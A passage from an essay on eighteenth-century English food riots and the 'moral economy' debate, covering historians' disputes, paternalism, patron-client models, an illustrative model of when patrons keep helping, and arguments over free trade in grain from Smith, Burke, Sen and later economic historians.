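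Griffin disputes this. He argues that farm workers often took the lead in market-town riots and started others in the countryside, and that there is little direct evidence that farmers sold them corn below the market price. He also notes that many labourers lived in towns and walked out to the fields each day. One of Thompson's own examples fits Griffin's view fairly well. The labourers who toured the Thames Valley in 1766 started out as gangs mending a turnpike road, and they called on everyone to go to Newbury and "make the bread cheaper".

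French crowds set prices in much the same way as English crowds, and they too did so more often from the 1690s. Riots in France tended to break out in grain-growing districts that merchants were emptying to supply Paris or the army, rather than where bread was most expensive. English crowds also stopped waggons and ships from taking corn away. But small peasants and vine-growers were more active in France than farm labourers were in England.

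### How often riots worked

Nobody has worked out what proportion of riots led to lower prices or more relief, and it would be hard to do. Farmers in a town that had never rioted might hold their prices down because of a riot ten miles away, so comparing the two towns would make riots look less effective than they were. The official market price could also rise after a riot while the poor were buying subsidised corn.

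Thompson thought riots probably did harm in the short term. Frightened farmers sometimes stayed away from market for weeks, and stopping the movement of grain made shortages worse elsewhere. Rose quotes a Birmingham man who recalled a crowd seizing the potatoes in the market, selling them cheaply and giving the owners the money. Nobody brought potatoes to the market for a month afterwards.

Roger Wells, who wrote the most detailed study of the dearths of the 1790s, called the moral economy "a recipe for disaster". He argued that riots kept food away and the empty markets then caused more riots, so suppressing the riots was the quickest way to prevent starvation in the most vulnerable towns. Thompson replied that Wells had few examples of price-setting that cut off later supplies, and that farmers who depended on local customers had to come back eventually. But he accepted that the blockades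 of 1795 could have been disastrous for Birmingham, Nottingham and Leicester, although they were not.

Bohstedt was more confident that riots worked, at least in Devon. He argued that people would not have rioted so often, or in such an orderly way, if they had gained nothing by it. John Walter and Keith Wrightson went further for the seventeenth century, writing that riots were "invariably successful" in getting the authorities to act on grievances. The case that riots worked is strongest on this point. Sherborne's crowd did not bring down the general price of wheat, but it got a relief scheme within about a week.

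Thompson also believed that, over two centuries, riots and the fear of them may have saved people from starving, because they pushed the authorities to provide relief. He noted that the south-west, where riots were common, also had the most local surges in deaths. This suggests that rioters there had good reason to be afraid, but it is weak evidence that rioting saved lives, since those deaths happened anyway.

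### Whether riots show a moral economy

Dale Williams, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the riots of 1766, accused Thompson of trying to replace economic explanations with moral ones. He argued in 1984 that the rioters all took part in a highly developed capitalist market. Thompson had never denied that rioters bought and sold in markets. Charlesworth and Randall replied that Williams was contradicting himself, and Thompson agreed. Williams's thesis described crowds that smashed millers' machinery as a punishment, and it reprinted anonymous letters threatening forestallers, regrators and farmers who sold by sample.

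John Stevenson raised a different objection in *The 'Moral Economy' of the English Crowd* (1985). He describes Thompson's method as an attempt to "decode" crowd actions and find the beliefs of ordinary people behind them. But he argues that rioters did not represent ordinary people, because they were a minority and mostly lived in towns. Thompson replied that studies of prices and of beliefs can complement each other, which is true but does not answer the objection. If most places did not riot, riots alone cannot prove that the whole population shared the rioters' views. Including Griffin's farm labourers would make the crowd more representative, but it would not show what people believed in villages that did not riot.

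Bohstedt explains riots by local politics more than by inherited belief. Riots worked best in small and medium-sized market towns, where rioters knew one another and had some connection with the people in charge. Both sides kept to what he calls a "protocol". As long as the crowd avoided violence and did not challenge property in general, magistrates might let it lower prices for a while, in large part to keep the peace. He prefers to call this "provision politics", and the Times Higher Education review of the 1992 conference essays reports his view that the rioters of 1740 were inventing new traditions rather than appealing to old ones. The events of 1693 suggest that price-setting, at least, began earlier.

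It is hard to choose between Thompson and Bohstedt because a rule can be both a belief and a good tactic. A crowd that paid for its corn may have thought paying was right, and it also had a better chance of staying out of prison. The best evidence for inherited belief is what people complained about. Many crowds cared whether a farmer sold from a sample or in the open market, and they used the language of the old laws to say so. A crowd that only wanted cheap bread had no need to care how the farmer sold his corn.

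### Why the starving rarely riot

Both explanations assume that rioters expected someone to respond. Bohstedt (2014), in *Food Riots and the Politics of Provisions in World History*, compares food protests and famines in countries including England, France, Ireland, India and China. He argues that hungry people riot only if they can act together and believe that the food they might get is worth the risk of punishment.

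Food riots broke out in Ireland during the famine of 1740–1. People in Dublin boarded a ship on the river, crowds in Munster tried to stop exports and set prices, and troops fired on a crowd that had stopped a boat loaded with oats at Carrick-on-Suir. Both the exports and the famine continued. Thompson suggested that this failure may have weakened the habit of rioting. Irish rioters had less influence over the gentry, many of whom lived elsewhere, and there was no poor law to provide relief once the authorities became frightened. There were only a few riots early in the famine of 1845–7, and the Queen's speech of 1847 praised the Irish for their "patience and resignation".

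Food riots in south India in 1918–19 resembled those Thompson described in England. In about 120 incidents, crowds stopped exports, forced prices down and pressed officials to act. David Arnold, who studied the riots, thinks the crowds achieved their aims, at least in the short term.

Thompson joked that the best thing rich countries could do for hungry ones was to send them experts in promoting riots. Wendy Thwaites, a historian of the Oxfordshire corn market, read the draft and rebuked him, saying that riots can only work if there are limits to how far the authorities will go to put them down. She described an armoured vehicle built for use against food rioters in Haiti, with nineteen weapon points, four grenade launchers and bodywork that could carry a 7,000-volt charge.

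## Why landowners and magistrates met their obligations

Landowners and magistrates could have had four motives for helping the poor in a bad year. One was fear of disorder. English food riots often worked because the authorities could not, or would not, crush them. Some believed they owed the poor this help, as Christians or because their families had always given it. Some wanted people to go on respecting their authority. Anyone who farmed or manufactured also needed workers fit enough to work.

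### Whether the rich ever protected the poor

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that no ruling class had ever looked after the poor as admirers of the past imagined. In their ideal, the rich would think for the poor, as officers do for their soldiers, and would ensure that the poor had food, clothes, housing, religious teaching and innocent amusement in return for work and attachment. Mill thought this picture was based on the conduct of "here and there an individual". He wrote that every powerful class had used its power selfishly and despised the people who worked for it.

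He accepted that the feelings had been real. In violent times, people without a protector were in constant danger, and they felt strong loyalty to anyone who kept them safe. Once the law protected everybody, he argued, the so-called protectors became the main people others needed protection from. His examples were the husbands and parents whose cruelty filled the police reports.

Thompson shared some of these doubts in "The Patricians and the Plebs", an essay in *Customs in Common* about the gentry and the common people. He observed that writers nearly always placed the good paternalist in the recent past. In 1774 the poet John Langhorne mourned the kind landlords of his parents' generation, but Sir Roger de Coverley, the kindly squire of the essayists, was already a quaint survivor sixty or seventy years earlier. Thompson also compared a historian's account of the English landed gentleman,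 whose house was the centre of local law, politics and culture, with an account of a slave-owner in colonial Brazil, who was judge, police and welfare agency to his people. He remarked that either account would fit a Roman patrician or a Virginian slave-holder with very little revision.

Mill's claim is convincing about affectionate guardianship over the whole of a poor person's life, but much less so about the narrower duty to keep food within reach during a dearth. Tudor and Stuart governments repeatedly ordered searches of barns in bad years between 1586 and 1631, so the effort went beyond the kindness of a few individuals. The leading inhabitants of Sherborne also sold wheat at a loss for a whole summer. People could do all this without loving the poor, so Mill may still have been right about motives.

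### Religion and custom

Thompson accepted that some gentry and professional men held to a genuine paternalist tradition. But the Church of England was poorly placed to hold the others to it. Politicians chose the bishops, cousins of the gentry took many country parishes, and many clergymen sat as magistrates, so few clergymen were likely to tell a landowner that he had failed in his duty.

Some clergymen took a relaxed view of their own obligations to the poor. On 6 March 1795, when the poor of his parish were getting subsidised brown bread, Parson James Woodforde recorded a dinner that included boiled chicken, a pig's face, pea soup, a rump of beef and a very large turkey. The menu, which Thompson quoted, shows that Woodforde did not think charity obliged him to eat less, but not that he was insincere about it.

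Custom probably did more than doctrine to make the rich meet their obligations. In 1707 tenants and officials of the Bishop of Winchester complained about his steward, Heron, who had been stopping small traditional payments. He had refused to give a manor court jury five shillings to drink the bishop's health, and to have the officers' horses shod, which never cost more than six or seven shillings. Heron answered that he sometimes interrupted these customs on purpose, because people had come to insist on the favours of earlier bishops as rights and so did not thank the present bishop for them.

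An obligation could develop without anyone believing in it much. A landowner gave something out of kindness or calculation, people came to expect it, and his successors could not stop it without a quarrel. Thompson argued that the gentry also had little authority to overrule the customs of the poor, because their own power rested on law and long possession.

### Authority as a performance

In Thompson's account, the gentry ruled mainly by what he called cultural hegemony, meaning that most people took the gentry's power to be part of the natural order. A labourer might resent the squire, and even poison his dogs at night, but he had no plan to replace him. The gentry could maintain this hegemony only with constant skill, display and concession.

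Great landowners spent much of their time behind their park walls and left business to their stewards. They appeared in state at the law courts, at hunts and in their own pews at church. Now and then they did something generous in public, such as roasting an ox, offering prizes at a race, or giving to charity when food was scarce. A writer in the *London Magazine* in 1738 recommended small prizes for the best dancers at village festivals, because the maids would then go back to work with "grateful Obedience to their Superiors".

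The duke of Montagu took the same care over an act of mercy in 1728, when he asked the government to spare John Potter, a servant sentenced to death for stealing the duke's hangings, and to transport him for life instead. But he wanted Potter to know nothing of the reprieve until the morning of the execution. Three days later he wrote again, because he worried that the letter might not arrive in time and the ladies of his family kept pressing him about it.

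The gentry could play the part of protector without giving up much, because other people took most of the blame for hardship. They let their land to tenant farmers, who hired the labourers. People blamed millers and dealers for expensive bread, and parish overseers for meagre poor relief. A magistrate might pull down cottages on the common in his own parish, pushing poor families into other parishes, and then win credit in court by siding with a pauper against the overseers of one of those parishes.

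A dearth put rulers under much closer scrutiny, but, as John Walter and Keith Wrightson describe, it also gave them a chance to strengthen their authority. Thompson noted that governments proclaimed national days of fasting as well as regulating markets. Because rioters often claimed to be enforcing the market laws, a magistrate could give them much of what they wanted and still appear to uphold the law.

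Gaining authority from a good deed does not prove that someone did it for that reason. A magistrate who searched barns out of conscience would have gained just as much respect. Rulers concerned with legitimacy also have a stronger reason to be seen helping than to provide enough food, and visible help can fall far short of what people need.

The poor were not easily fooled by the rich. A handbill in Norwich in 1793 said that the late Lord Buckingham had received £30,000 a year "For setting his Arse in the House of Lords and doing nothing". Thompson thought that deference was one part self-interest, one part pretence and only one part awe. People deferred in return for substantial benefits, and they saw what a gentleman considered a gift as something they had obtained from him. Thompson concluded that the poor imposed some of the duties of paternalism on the rich, just as the rich imposed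 deference on the poor.

### Fear under a weak state

Landowners who distrusted the Crown did not want it to have a strong force at home. The army was small for keeping order and was badly overstretched in the riots of 1766, and an officer who used troops against civilians could be taken to court. In Thompson's account, the gentry accepted the crowd's freedom to riot in return for a limited monarchy and a weak state. They could have disciplined the crowd only by acting together, and before the 1790s they were too busy fighting one another over the profits of office.

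It was dangerous for magistrates to use force against a crowd without having enough to control it. In Newcastle in 1740, magistrates fired on a crowd outside the Guildhall and killed at least one person. The crowd broke in, wrecked the benches of justice, threw out the town's records and took £1,500. It killed none of the magistrates, but marched them home in a mock triumph.

The response to a disturbance could depend on whose property was at stake. At Taunton in Somerset in 1753, the crowd's main enemy was Burcher, who ran the town mills and, according to a letter to the government, "instead of corn grinds the poor". Earl Poulett, the Crown's chief representative in the county, reported that magistrates were afraid to act because they had hardly any troops. Gentlemen asked the crowd what it wanted, then promised to prosecute the millers and bakers, and to buy corn and bring it to market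 themselves in small quantities. Poulett was willing to have some of the ringleaders convicted, but the town and the local gentry were against it.

In West Yorkshire that year, rioters attacked toll roads and threatened to kill magistrates and pull down their houses. A landowner named Lascelles led his tenants and followers against the rioters, thrashed them and took ten prisoners. Henry Pelham, the prime minister, urged other gentlemen to follow his example. Pelham thought troops would not be enough, because the trouble would return when they left unless people could see that the county's leading men opposed it.

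Neither Somerset nor Yorkshire could rely on soldiers. But at Taunton, in Somerset, much of the cost of giving in to the crowd would fall on millers and bakers, while in Yorkshire the crowd was attacking the gentry. Fear seems to have made the gentry most willing to help the poor when others paid for it. Two cases cannot prove this, but they fit the complaint at Oxford that the university kept bread cheap at the bakers' expense.

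The gentry worried about damage, their own safety and loss of face in the neighbourhood, but until the French Revolution they did not seriously expect the poor to overthrow them. Some of the Somerset rioters had begun to ask why some people should be rich and others poor, yet Poulett apologised to the government for bothering it with such "little disturbances".

The famines of the 1590s and 1620s in north-west England offer a rough test of what happened where the authorities did not fear disorder. Buchanan Sharp wrote that the poor there "starved to death quietly" and caused their governors no trouble. This is what one would expect if fear of disorder was the main reason the poor received help. But local corn was so scarce that even a frightened magistrate would have had less to hand out.

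### The need for workers

Employers had an interest in keeping their workers alive, but it was weakest when the workers most needed help. The government's dearth orders of 1595 forbade clothiers to close down, which suggests that some employers would otherwise have let their workers go during a slump. A farmer had a better reason to feed his workers than a clothier who could not sell his cloth, because the farmer wanted the same people for the next harvest.

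During the eighteenth century, fewer workers lived or ate with their employers, and more moved from job to job. In 1724 Daniel Defoe published an imaginary conversation between a magistrate and Edmund, a cloth worker who had been neglecting his work. When the magistrate mentions Edmund's master, Edmund objects that he hopes he is his own master, though he will accept the word "employer". Defoe sided with the employers and complained that workers were lazy when trade was good and left the parish to support their families when it was bad.

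Thompson thought that employers wanted to keep workers' respect while giving up responsibility for their food and lodging, and they complained when that respect declined. Free labour weakened the bond between them, since workers could leave in a boom and employers could dismiss them in a slump.

The need for labour explains farmers' behaviour better than magistrates'. The great landowners who sat as magistrates mostly did not employ local labourers directly. High corn prices could even benefit them by helping their tenants pay the rent. When they sold corn cheaply in a dearth, they were probably thinking more about order and reputation than about labour for next year's harvest.

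Mill saw another difficulty in using protection to keep a loyal workforce. He thought the gentry of southern England might keep some of their labourers' old deference for a while by offering high wages, constant work and guaranteed support. But he argued that nobody could guarantee subsistence for long without making people work and pressing them not to have large families, and that this compulsion would destroy the affection the guarantee was supposed to create.

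### Scott and Popkin on peasant villages

James Scott's study of peasant villages gives more weight to belief. According to *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009), Scott pairs the right to subsistence with a norm of reciprocity, and argues that rebellion becomes more likely where enough peasants are indignant that landlords or officials have violated them. On this view, a patron who helps in a bad year is protecting his legitimacy. *Moral Economy in Its Place* describes fairness over subsistence goods as a threshold in Scott's theory, at which people's judgements of a powerful person's legitimacy could change sharply.

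Scott traced these beliefs to memories of famine. Villagers who had lived close to starvation valued customs that spread the risk, and were wary of new crops or methods that might fail. According to the New York Review of Books, he thought that the French colonial government in Vietnam took over communal lands and free forests and fisheries and sold them off, and that villages gradually lost their own arrangements for supporting the poor.

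Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that villagers and patrons calculate their own interests. In passages quoted in a review by Jörg Hartmann, Popkin argues that peasants try to raise their standard of living as well as protect it, and that conflicts between individual and group interests limit their cooperation. He regards villages as corporations rather than communes, and a patron with several different ties to the same peasants as a monopolist rather than a paternalist. A family whose landlord is also its lender and employer has few alternatives, so he can set the terms of his help.

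The economist Marcel Fafchamps argues in *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies* (1992) that Scott did not explain why people kept their promises to help when they could gain by breaking them. Popkin, he adds, had plenty of evidence of cheating but could not account for the many well-documented networks in which people did help one another.

Fafchamps uses the theory of repeated games to reconcile moral obligation with self-interest, building on an argument by Richard Posner. Suppose farmers agree to share their crops. If they will only do this once, whoever has a good harvest does better by keeping it, so nobody shares. If they expect to go on dealing with each other, a farmer who refuses to share can lose help in later years. The closer people live to starvation, the more they fear this loss and the more sharing that fear can support. Many arrangements could survive on this basis,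 and ideas of fairness help people settle on one.

The rich gain little from sharing risks with the poor, because they have savings of their own. Fafchamps suggests that the poor persuade them to take part by offering small gifts, labour on demand and news of good bargains. He describes the patron's chance to exploit his clients as compensation for staying in the arrangement. The clients tolerate this exploitation because a drought or a plague of locusts hits all the poor at once, and only someone with stored wealth can help them then.

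Old people are a harder case because they will probably need more help than they can repay, and they have too few years left for a threat to withhold future help to carry much force. The young as a group would therefore gain by abandoning them. Fafchamps thinks this may be why preindustrial societies often gave the old so much political power and control over land and livestock, so that they had leverage over the people who supported them even when they had nothing more to offer.

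This account shows that self-interest can sustain a subsistence norm, but not that it sustained any particular one. A landlord who believes in the norm and one who acts only from long-term self-interest will behave the same way as long as the relationship benefits them. Telling them apart would require evidence from places where the relationship no longer benefited the landlord.

### Nigeria and Bengal

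Michael Watts, who studied food and famine among the Hausa of northern Nigeria, took the belief in subsistence seriously but did not assume the rulers were kind. In a passage of *Silent Violence* (1983) that Thompson quotes with approval, he says that the moral economy there "was not especially moral". The Muslim rulers of the caliphate met their obligations because both they and their subjects depended on the arrangement for their survival. Aid to the poor helped to maintain a social order from which the rulers took a great deal.

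Paul Greenough describes a more fragile tie between patrons and the poor in Bengal. He found that peasants in a crisis spoke of needing "boons", "help" and "gifts", and seldom of rights. In the tradition he studied, prosperity passes down from the goddess Laksmi, and from kings, patrons and parents. When the gifts stopped, people waited for them to resume or looked for a new patron. He interprets the begging of the 1943–44 famine, including the display of dying children, as an attempt to restart the gifts.

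Greenough also claimed that male heads of households deliberately abandoned wives and children so that the family line could survive, and that the victims accepted this. Thompson thought Greenough was relying on very few accounts. Some men may have left to look for work and send money home, and parents who sold their children may have been trying to save them. Thompson also objected to Greenough's contrast between a language of gifts and a European language of rights. "Reciprocity" and "legitimacy" are mostly historians' terms, and English rioters did not use them either.

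Some English rioters claimed to be carrying out the law, whereas a person who regards help as a gift has less ground for complaint when it ends. The starving in Calcutta could appeal to other people's benevolence, but they had little power to frighten anyone or to offer useful work, and for very many of them the appeal failed. Their case suggests that belief alone is a weak motive for helping the poor, although war and government policy also shaped that famine.

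### When a patron keeps helping

A simple illustrative model with invented numbers shows how the motives can add up. Suppose that a bad year comes with probability *p*, and that helping a client through it costs the patron *h*. Helping prevents unrest that would cost him *r* and gives him satisfaction worth *a*, so the net cost is *c* = *h* − *r* − *a*. The client's work and loyal service are worth *b* a year to the patron, and he loses them for good if he refuses to help. He values each year at *d* times the year before, where *d* is less than 1.

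Fear of disorder belongs in *r*, religious or customary belief in *a*, and the need for labour in *b*. Legitimacy belongs partly in *r* and partly in *b*, because people who accept a patron's authority cause him less trouble and serve him better.

When a bad year comes, the patron pays *c* at once and keeps a tie worth *b* − *pc* in an average future year. The value of all those future years together is (*b* − *pc*)*d*/(1 − *d*). He keeps helping if this is at least as large as *c*, which gives the condition

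*c*(1 + *pd*/(1 − *d*)) ≤ *bd*/(1 − *d*).

If *c* is 10, *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.9, the left side is 28 and the right side is 9*b*, so the tie must be worth at least 3.11 a year. Help costs an average of 2 a year, but the patron wants a higher return because he pays now and benefits later. The table uses the same *p* and *d* and adds the other motives.

| Motives at work | *h* | *r* | *a* | *c* | Lowest *b* at which he helps |
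|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for labour only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.11 |
| Labour and fear | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.87 |
| Labour, fear and some belief | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Fear and strong belief | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If *b* is zero, the future doesn't affect the patron's decision. The patron then helps only if fear and belief together (*r* + *a*) are at least as great as the full cost of helping (*h*) each time. Anything that makes repression easier, as the Volunteers did in the 1790s, lowers *r* and makes help less likely.

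Ties can also weaken while labour is still useful. Suppose the worker has a 30 per cent chance each year of moving away, whatever the patron does. This reduces *d* from 0.9 to 0.63, and with *c* at 10 the tie must now be worth 7.87 a year instead of 3.11. Edmund's freedom to change employers was good for him in many ways, but it gave any one employer less reason to support him through a bad winter.

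Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion (1993) modelled households that may each need the other's help, whereas the patron in the model here never needs any. Jean-Philippe Platteau, as Fafchamps reports, emphasised that help can take the form of grain, credit, land or labour. Lending a poor family a field in spring may cost the patron less than feeding them after the harvest. Rachel Kranton (1996) modelled how markets affect the exchange of favours. As it becomes easier to get what one needs from strangers, losing a partner hurts less, so the exchange becomes harder to enforce. As more people turn to the market, it also becomes easier for others to use.

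The illustration includes only one patron. Corn that one landowner sells cheaply may prevent a riot that would have harmed all his neighbours, so each landowner would prefer someone else to provide it. The joint subscription at Sherborne dealt with this problem for one summer. The model also holds the cost of help constant, but a severe famine raises it and may leave the patron's clients too weak to work.

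A more serious omission is that *a* changes. People learn what they owe partly by seeing others meet their obligations, and the Winchester tenants had come to regard old favours as rights because one bishop after another had granted them. If patrons stop helping because they no longer benefit from the tie, their children may grow up without the habit and feel less shame at refusing. The loss of self-interest as a motive could then weaken shame as a motive, though perhaps not for a generation.

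## The case for free trade in grain, and how it fared

In the "Digression concerning the Corn Trade" in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the poor could get through a bad harvest without anyone feeling a duty to feed them. He claimed that a dealer who cares only about his own profit will share out scarce grain better than a magistrate who tries to keep it cheap. The Digression was very influential. Officials in western India cited it as their authority when they refused to import grain and sell it near cost during the famine of 1812.

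### Making a short harvest last

A harvest has to feed people for a year. Suppose it is a quarter smaller than usual and little grain comes in from abroad. If people keep eating at the normal rate, the grain will run out after nine months. If they cut back straight after the harvest, they need to eat a quarter less. If they wait six months, they will have to halve what they eat for the rest of the year.

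Smith thought high prices make people economise on grain before it runs out, and that dealers have good reason to set them at about the right level. If a dealer asks too much, he will still have corn in store when the next crop comes in, and some will have rotted. If he asks too little, he gives up profit he could have made later and helps bring on a famine before the next harvest. He does best by spreading his sales over the whole year, which is also what the public needs. Smith compared him to a ship's master who puts the crew on short rations when provisions are running low. An overcautious master may do this needlessly, but the crew will suffer less than if the food runs out at sea.

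Smith defended forestallers in the same way. Someone who buys corn to resell it is betting that the price will rise. If he is wrong, he loses money on the corn and on storing it. If he is right, he has made people feel the shortage a little sooner, and so less severely. Smith compared the fear of forestallers to the fear of witches, and expected it to fade once the law stopped prosecuting them.

Smith argued that dealers under free trade could not push up the price of grain by keeping it off the market. He agreed that a single company that owned the whole crop might do this, as the Dutch were said to destroy spices in the Moluccas. But no group of merchants had enough money to buy up a large country's crop. The people who sold it, from farmers to bakers, were too numerous and scattered to conspire, and anyone who held out for more would lose customers to his rivals.

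Free trade also helps even out supplies between places. Drought does the most harm on dry, high ground and heavy rain on wet, low ground, so a bad season rarely ruins the crop everywhere in a large country. Dealers can make money by carrying grain from districts with plenty to those that are short.

Smith argued that if magistrates order dealers to sell at a "reasonable" price, either dealers will keep their corn away from the market and people will go hungry at once, or dealers will bring it and people will eat it too fast.

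He also thought the old market laws reduced the amount of corn farmers grew. A farmer who had to sell directly to consumers kept much of his money tied up in granaries and stackyards. If he could sell his crop to a dealer as soon as he had threshed it, he could put all his money back into the land. Dealers made most of their profit in dear years and needed it to cover their losses in other years. If crowds could plunder them in dear years, respectable people would stay out of the trade.

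Smith allowed some exceptions. An exporter might make a dearth at home worse by sending corn to a starving neighbour, so his interests could conflict with the public's. A Swiss canton or a small Italian state might sometimes have to restrict exports, although France or England hardly ever would. Smith also accepted that governments had to give way to popular feeling about food, as they did with religion, to keep the peace.

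Smith's reasoning is stronger than his historical evidence. He asserted that every European famine since about 1500 had come from governments using "improper means" to relieve a dearth, but he named none of these famines. His only example was from Bengal, where he thought the East India Company's restrictions on the rice trade had perhaps turned a recent dearth into a famine. Thompson preferred the explanation of the historian H. Sur, who blamed the collapse of the old Mughal administration.

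### Burke and the limits of government

Edmund Burke, a politician who also farmed, took a harder line in *Thoughts and Details on Scarcity*. He sent this memorandum to the prime minister, William Pitt, in November 1795 because he was alarmed by proposals to have magistrates raise farm labourers' pay. His executors published it in 1800 and worked in fragments of a longer, unfinished piece.

Smith had argued that price limits would fail. Burke thought that governments should not even try to feed people, because "To provide for us in our necessities is not in the power of Government". He argued that a farmer with a poor crop needed a higher price to make up for it, and that denying him that price undermined production. He thought public granaries would be expensive and full of spoiled corn, and that people who came to depend on them would turn on the government in the first shortage. Burke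 called the laws of commerce the laws of nature, and therefore of God.

Burke regarded labour as a commodity whose price depended on demand, not on what the labourer needed to live. This did not worry him much, because he thought a farmer had even more reason to keep his men in good condition than his horses. He knew that this reasoning did not cover people who were old or ill, or who had more children than their wages could support. He wrote that a man who could claim nothing under the rules of commerce and justice came under the "jurisdiction of mercy".

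Burke considered charity a binding duty on all Christians, second only to paying their debts. But he wanted each giver to decide whom to help, when and how much, and he said that magistrates had no business interfering. This left the poor with no means of enforcing the duty. *Justice and charity* (Chountis, 2022) examines the influence of Aristotelian and Anglican ideas on the memorandum.

He also played down how much the rich could do. He claimed that if the poor cut the throats of all the rich and shared out everything they consumed in a year, each labourer would not get even one supper of bread and cheese. That may be a fair warning against expecting much from plunder, but relief could achieve more than it suggests. The leading inhabitants of Sherborne had subsidised wheat for the town's neediest families for a whole summer for no more than about £200.

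Burke's experience as a farmer raises a difficulty for Smith. He recalled that both farmers and dealers had misjudged the harvest of 1794. He sold all his wheat at £14 a load, which he thought reasonable, and found he could have got thirty guineas (£31 10s) at the end of the season. The price had more than doubled, so on Smith's reasoning people had eaten too much in the early months. Dealers can spread a crop over the year only if they know roughly how big it is. Magistrates probably knew no better, and a price limit would have made things worse. A national survey of the harvest might have helped, but Burke distrusted the one the government had begun.

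### Who eats less

Smith assumed that people buy less bread when it becomes expensive. *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* gives a contemporary account of what labourers did. In a normal year they might spend half of each shilling on bread and half on coarse meat and vegetables, but when bread was expensive they spent the whole shilling on it. If the price had doubled, they would have eaten as much bread as before.

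This does not refute Smith, because a short crop forces somebody to eat less. But it does mean that the price has to rise a long way, until people have nothing else to cut. In 1796 the agricultural writer Arthur Young calculated that the wheat crop had fallen short by less than 25 per cent, while the price had risen by 81 per cent. If farmers sold three-quarters of the usual amount at that price, they took in 0.75 × 1.81 = 1.36 times as much money as usual, and a smaller shortfall would have earned them even more. Young put the extra profit to agriculture at £20 million. A century earlier, Charles Davenant had estimated that a harvest one-tenth short raised the price by three-tenths, which would increase revenue by 17 per cent.

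Not every farmer gained this much. The economic historian J. D. Gould pointed out that in a bad year small growers needed their whole crop for seed and their own food. The table applies Young's figures to farms that harvest 100 bushels in a normal year and 75 in the bad year, and keep the same amount for themselves in both years.

| Bushels kept | Sold in a normal year | Sold in the bad year | Change in revenue |
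|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | +36% |
| 20 | 80 | 55 | +24% |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | +6% |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | −32% |

On these assumptions, a farmer who kept more than about 44 bushels lost money. Large farmers, who sold most of what they grew, did very well.

Prices can rise this much under honest competition when people will give up almost anything else before bread, so high revenues are not evidence of a conspiracy. But the comparison with a ship is misleading, because a ship's master does not get richer by cutting the rations. Thompson accepted that no single farmer or dealer could act as a monopolist. He asked instead whether farmers and dealers as a group could exploit their control of a necessity, especially after several years of high prices and easier credit from country banks had allowed even small farmers to wait for a better price. Smith could have answered that corn held back in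 October can be eaten in June. Waiting does harm, however, if farmers hold on to more than people will need before the next harvest, or if the poor cannot afford the October price.

A ship's master also gives every sailor the same ration, while in a market people who can pay more get more. Suppose the crop is a quarter short, and the richer half of the population normally eats half the grain. If the richer half does not cut back, the poorer half must eat half as much as usual. Douglas Hay, a historian of crime, estimated that in hard years perhaps 20 per cent of the English population could not have bought enough bread without help, even if they had bought nothing else, and that in a very hard year it could be 45 per cent.

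One way around this is to let the price rise and give the poor money to pay it. In 1802 a corn merchant at Whittlesford in Cambridgeshire recorded in his diary that he had bought 320 quarters of rye at 50s a quarter and could have sold it for 122s a quarter a year later. The poor got their flour cheaply, and the parish paid him the difference. He called it "a Blessing to the Poor and good to me". At those prices his profit was about £1,150, part of which came from ratepayers.

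### Hunger where there is food

The economist Amartya Sen developed the point about income into a general theory of famine in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He uses the term "entitlements" for a person's legal means of getting food, such as growing it, buying it or receiving it from an employer. People starve when their entitlements no longer provide enough food, which can happen even if the total supply has hardly fallen.

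A weaver might earn 8s a week and need 4s worth of bread. If a dearth doubles the price of bread, he needs 8s for the same amount. But other families are also spending everything on bread and have stopped buying cloth, so his earnings fall to 4s. He can buy only half the bread he needs, though the harvest may have been only a quarter short. In Bengal in 1873, weavers, metalworkers, carpenters and fishermen were among the first to starve, before the small farmers and field labourers.

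Under free trade, grain may leave the places where people are hungriest, because merchants send it wherever customers can pay. A district full of unemployed weavers may offer less than a prosperous one farther away. Sen observes that Smith's argument concerns how efficiently a market meets demand from people with money and does not address the needs of those who have none.

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943. He calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and larger than in 1941, when there was no famine. Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think the shortage was much worse. Sen's theory does not depend on the size of the shortage, because even in a severe one some people eat and others do not. But the size matters for relief. If there is enough grain nearby, giving the poor money will bring it to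 them. If there is not, the extra money mostly raises the price and shifts the hunger onto people just too well off to qualify for relief, as the Exmouth protesters of 1801 suspected. Governments then have to bring in food as well.

### Markets, prices and deaths

Karl Gunnar Persson's *Grain Markets in Europe, 1500–1900* (1999) provides the best long-run evidence for free trade. Persson found that prices swung violently when markets were local, because each district had to cover a bad harvest from its own small stocks. As transport became cheaper and merchants linked more towns, the swings became smaller. This supports Smith's claim that trade spreads the effects of a bad harvest. But Persson also argues that regulation became obsolete because markets had improved, which implies that controls may have made some sense while trade was slow and expensive. Steadier prices also do not necessarily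 reduce hunger, because a family without wages still cannot buy bread.

Ó Gráda tested whether markets break down during famines. If merchants stop moving grain or hoard too much of it, price gaps between towns should widen and prices should follow an unusual path through the season. He studied the French famines of 1693–4 and 1709–10 with Jean-Michel Chevet, as well as the Irish famine of the 1840s and the Finnish famine of 1868. He found that, on the whole, markets worked about as well as in ordinary years, which is good evidence against blaming these famines on hoarders. But more than a million people died in the French famine of 1693–4 and about a million in Ireland, so many people can starve even when grain markets work normally. His results do not show how many more would have died without trade.

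France twice tried to free its grain trade. In 1763 and 1764 the royal government lifted most controls on internal trade and allowed exports. Several poor harvests followed, prices rose steeply, and by the end of 1770 ministers were bringing the controls back. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, an economist who became finance minister in 1774, freed the internal trade again that September, just after another bad harvest. In April and May 1775 about 300 riots, known as the Flour War, broke out in and around the Paris region. Crowds set prices much as they did in England. The government sent in about 25,000 troops and hanged two men in Paris.

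Neither attempt was a fair test of Smith's theory. Bad harvests would have raised prices under any policy, and merchants who expected the government to change its mind had little reason to build stores or buy barges. The Flour War does show that a government might need an army to keep trade free in a bad year, whereas Smith's theory assumes that dealers can safely hold their stocks until summer.

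Turgot had earlier shown that a government could keep the grain trade free and still make the rich meet an obligation to the poor. He was royal governor of the Limousin, a poor region in central France, during a famine in 1770. He refused to limit grain prices, but organised public works and ordered landowners to feed their sharecroppers until the next harvest. Burke, who wanted magistrates kept out of charity, would have objected to that order.

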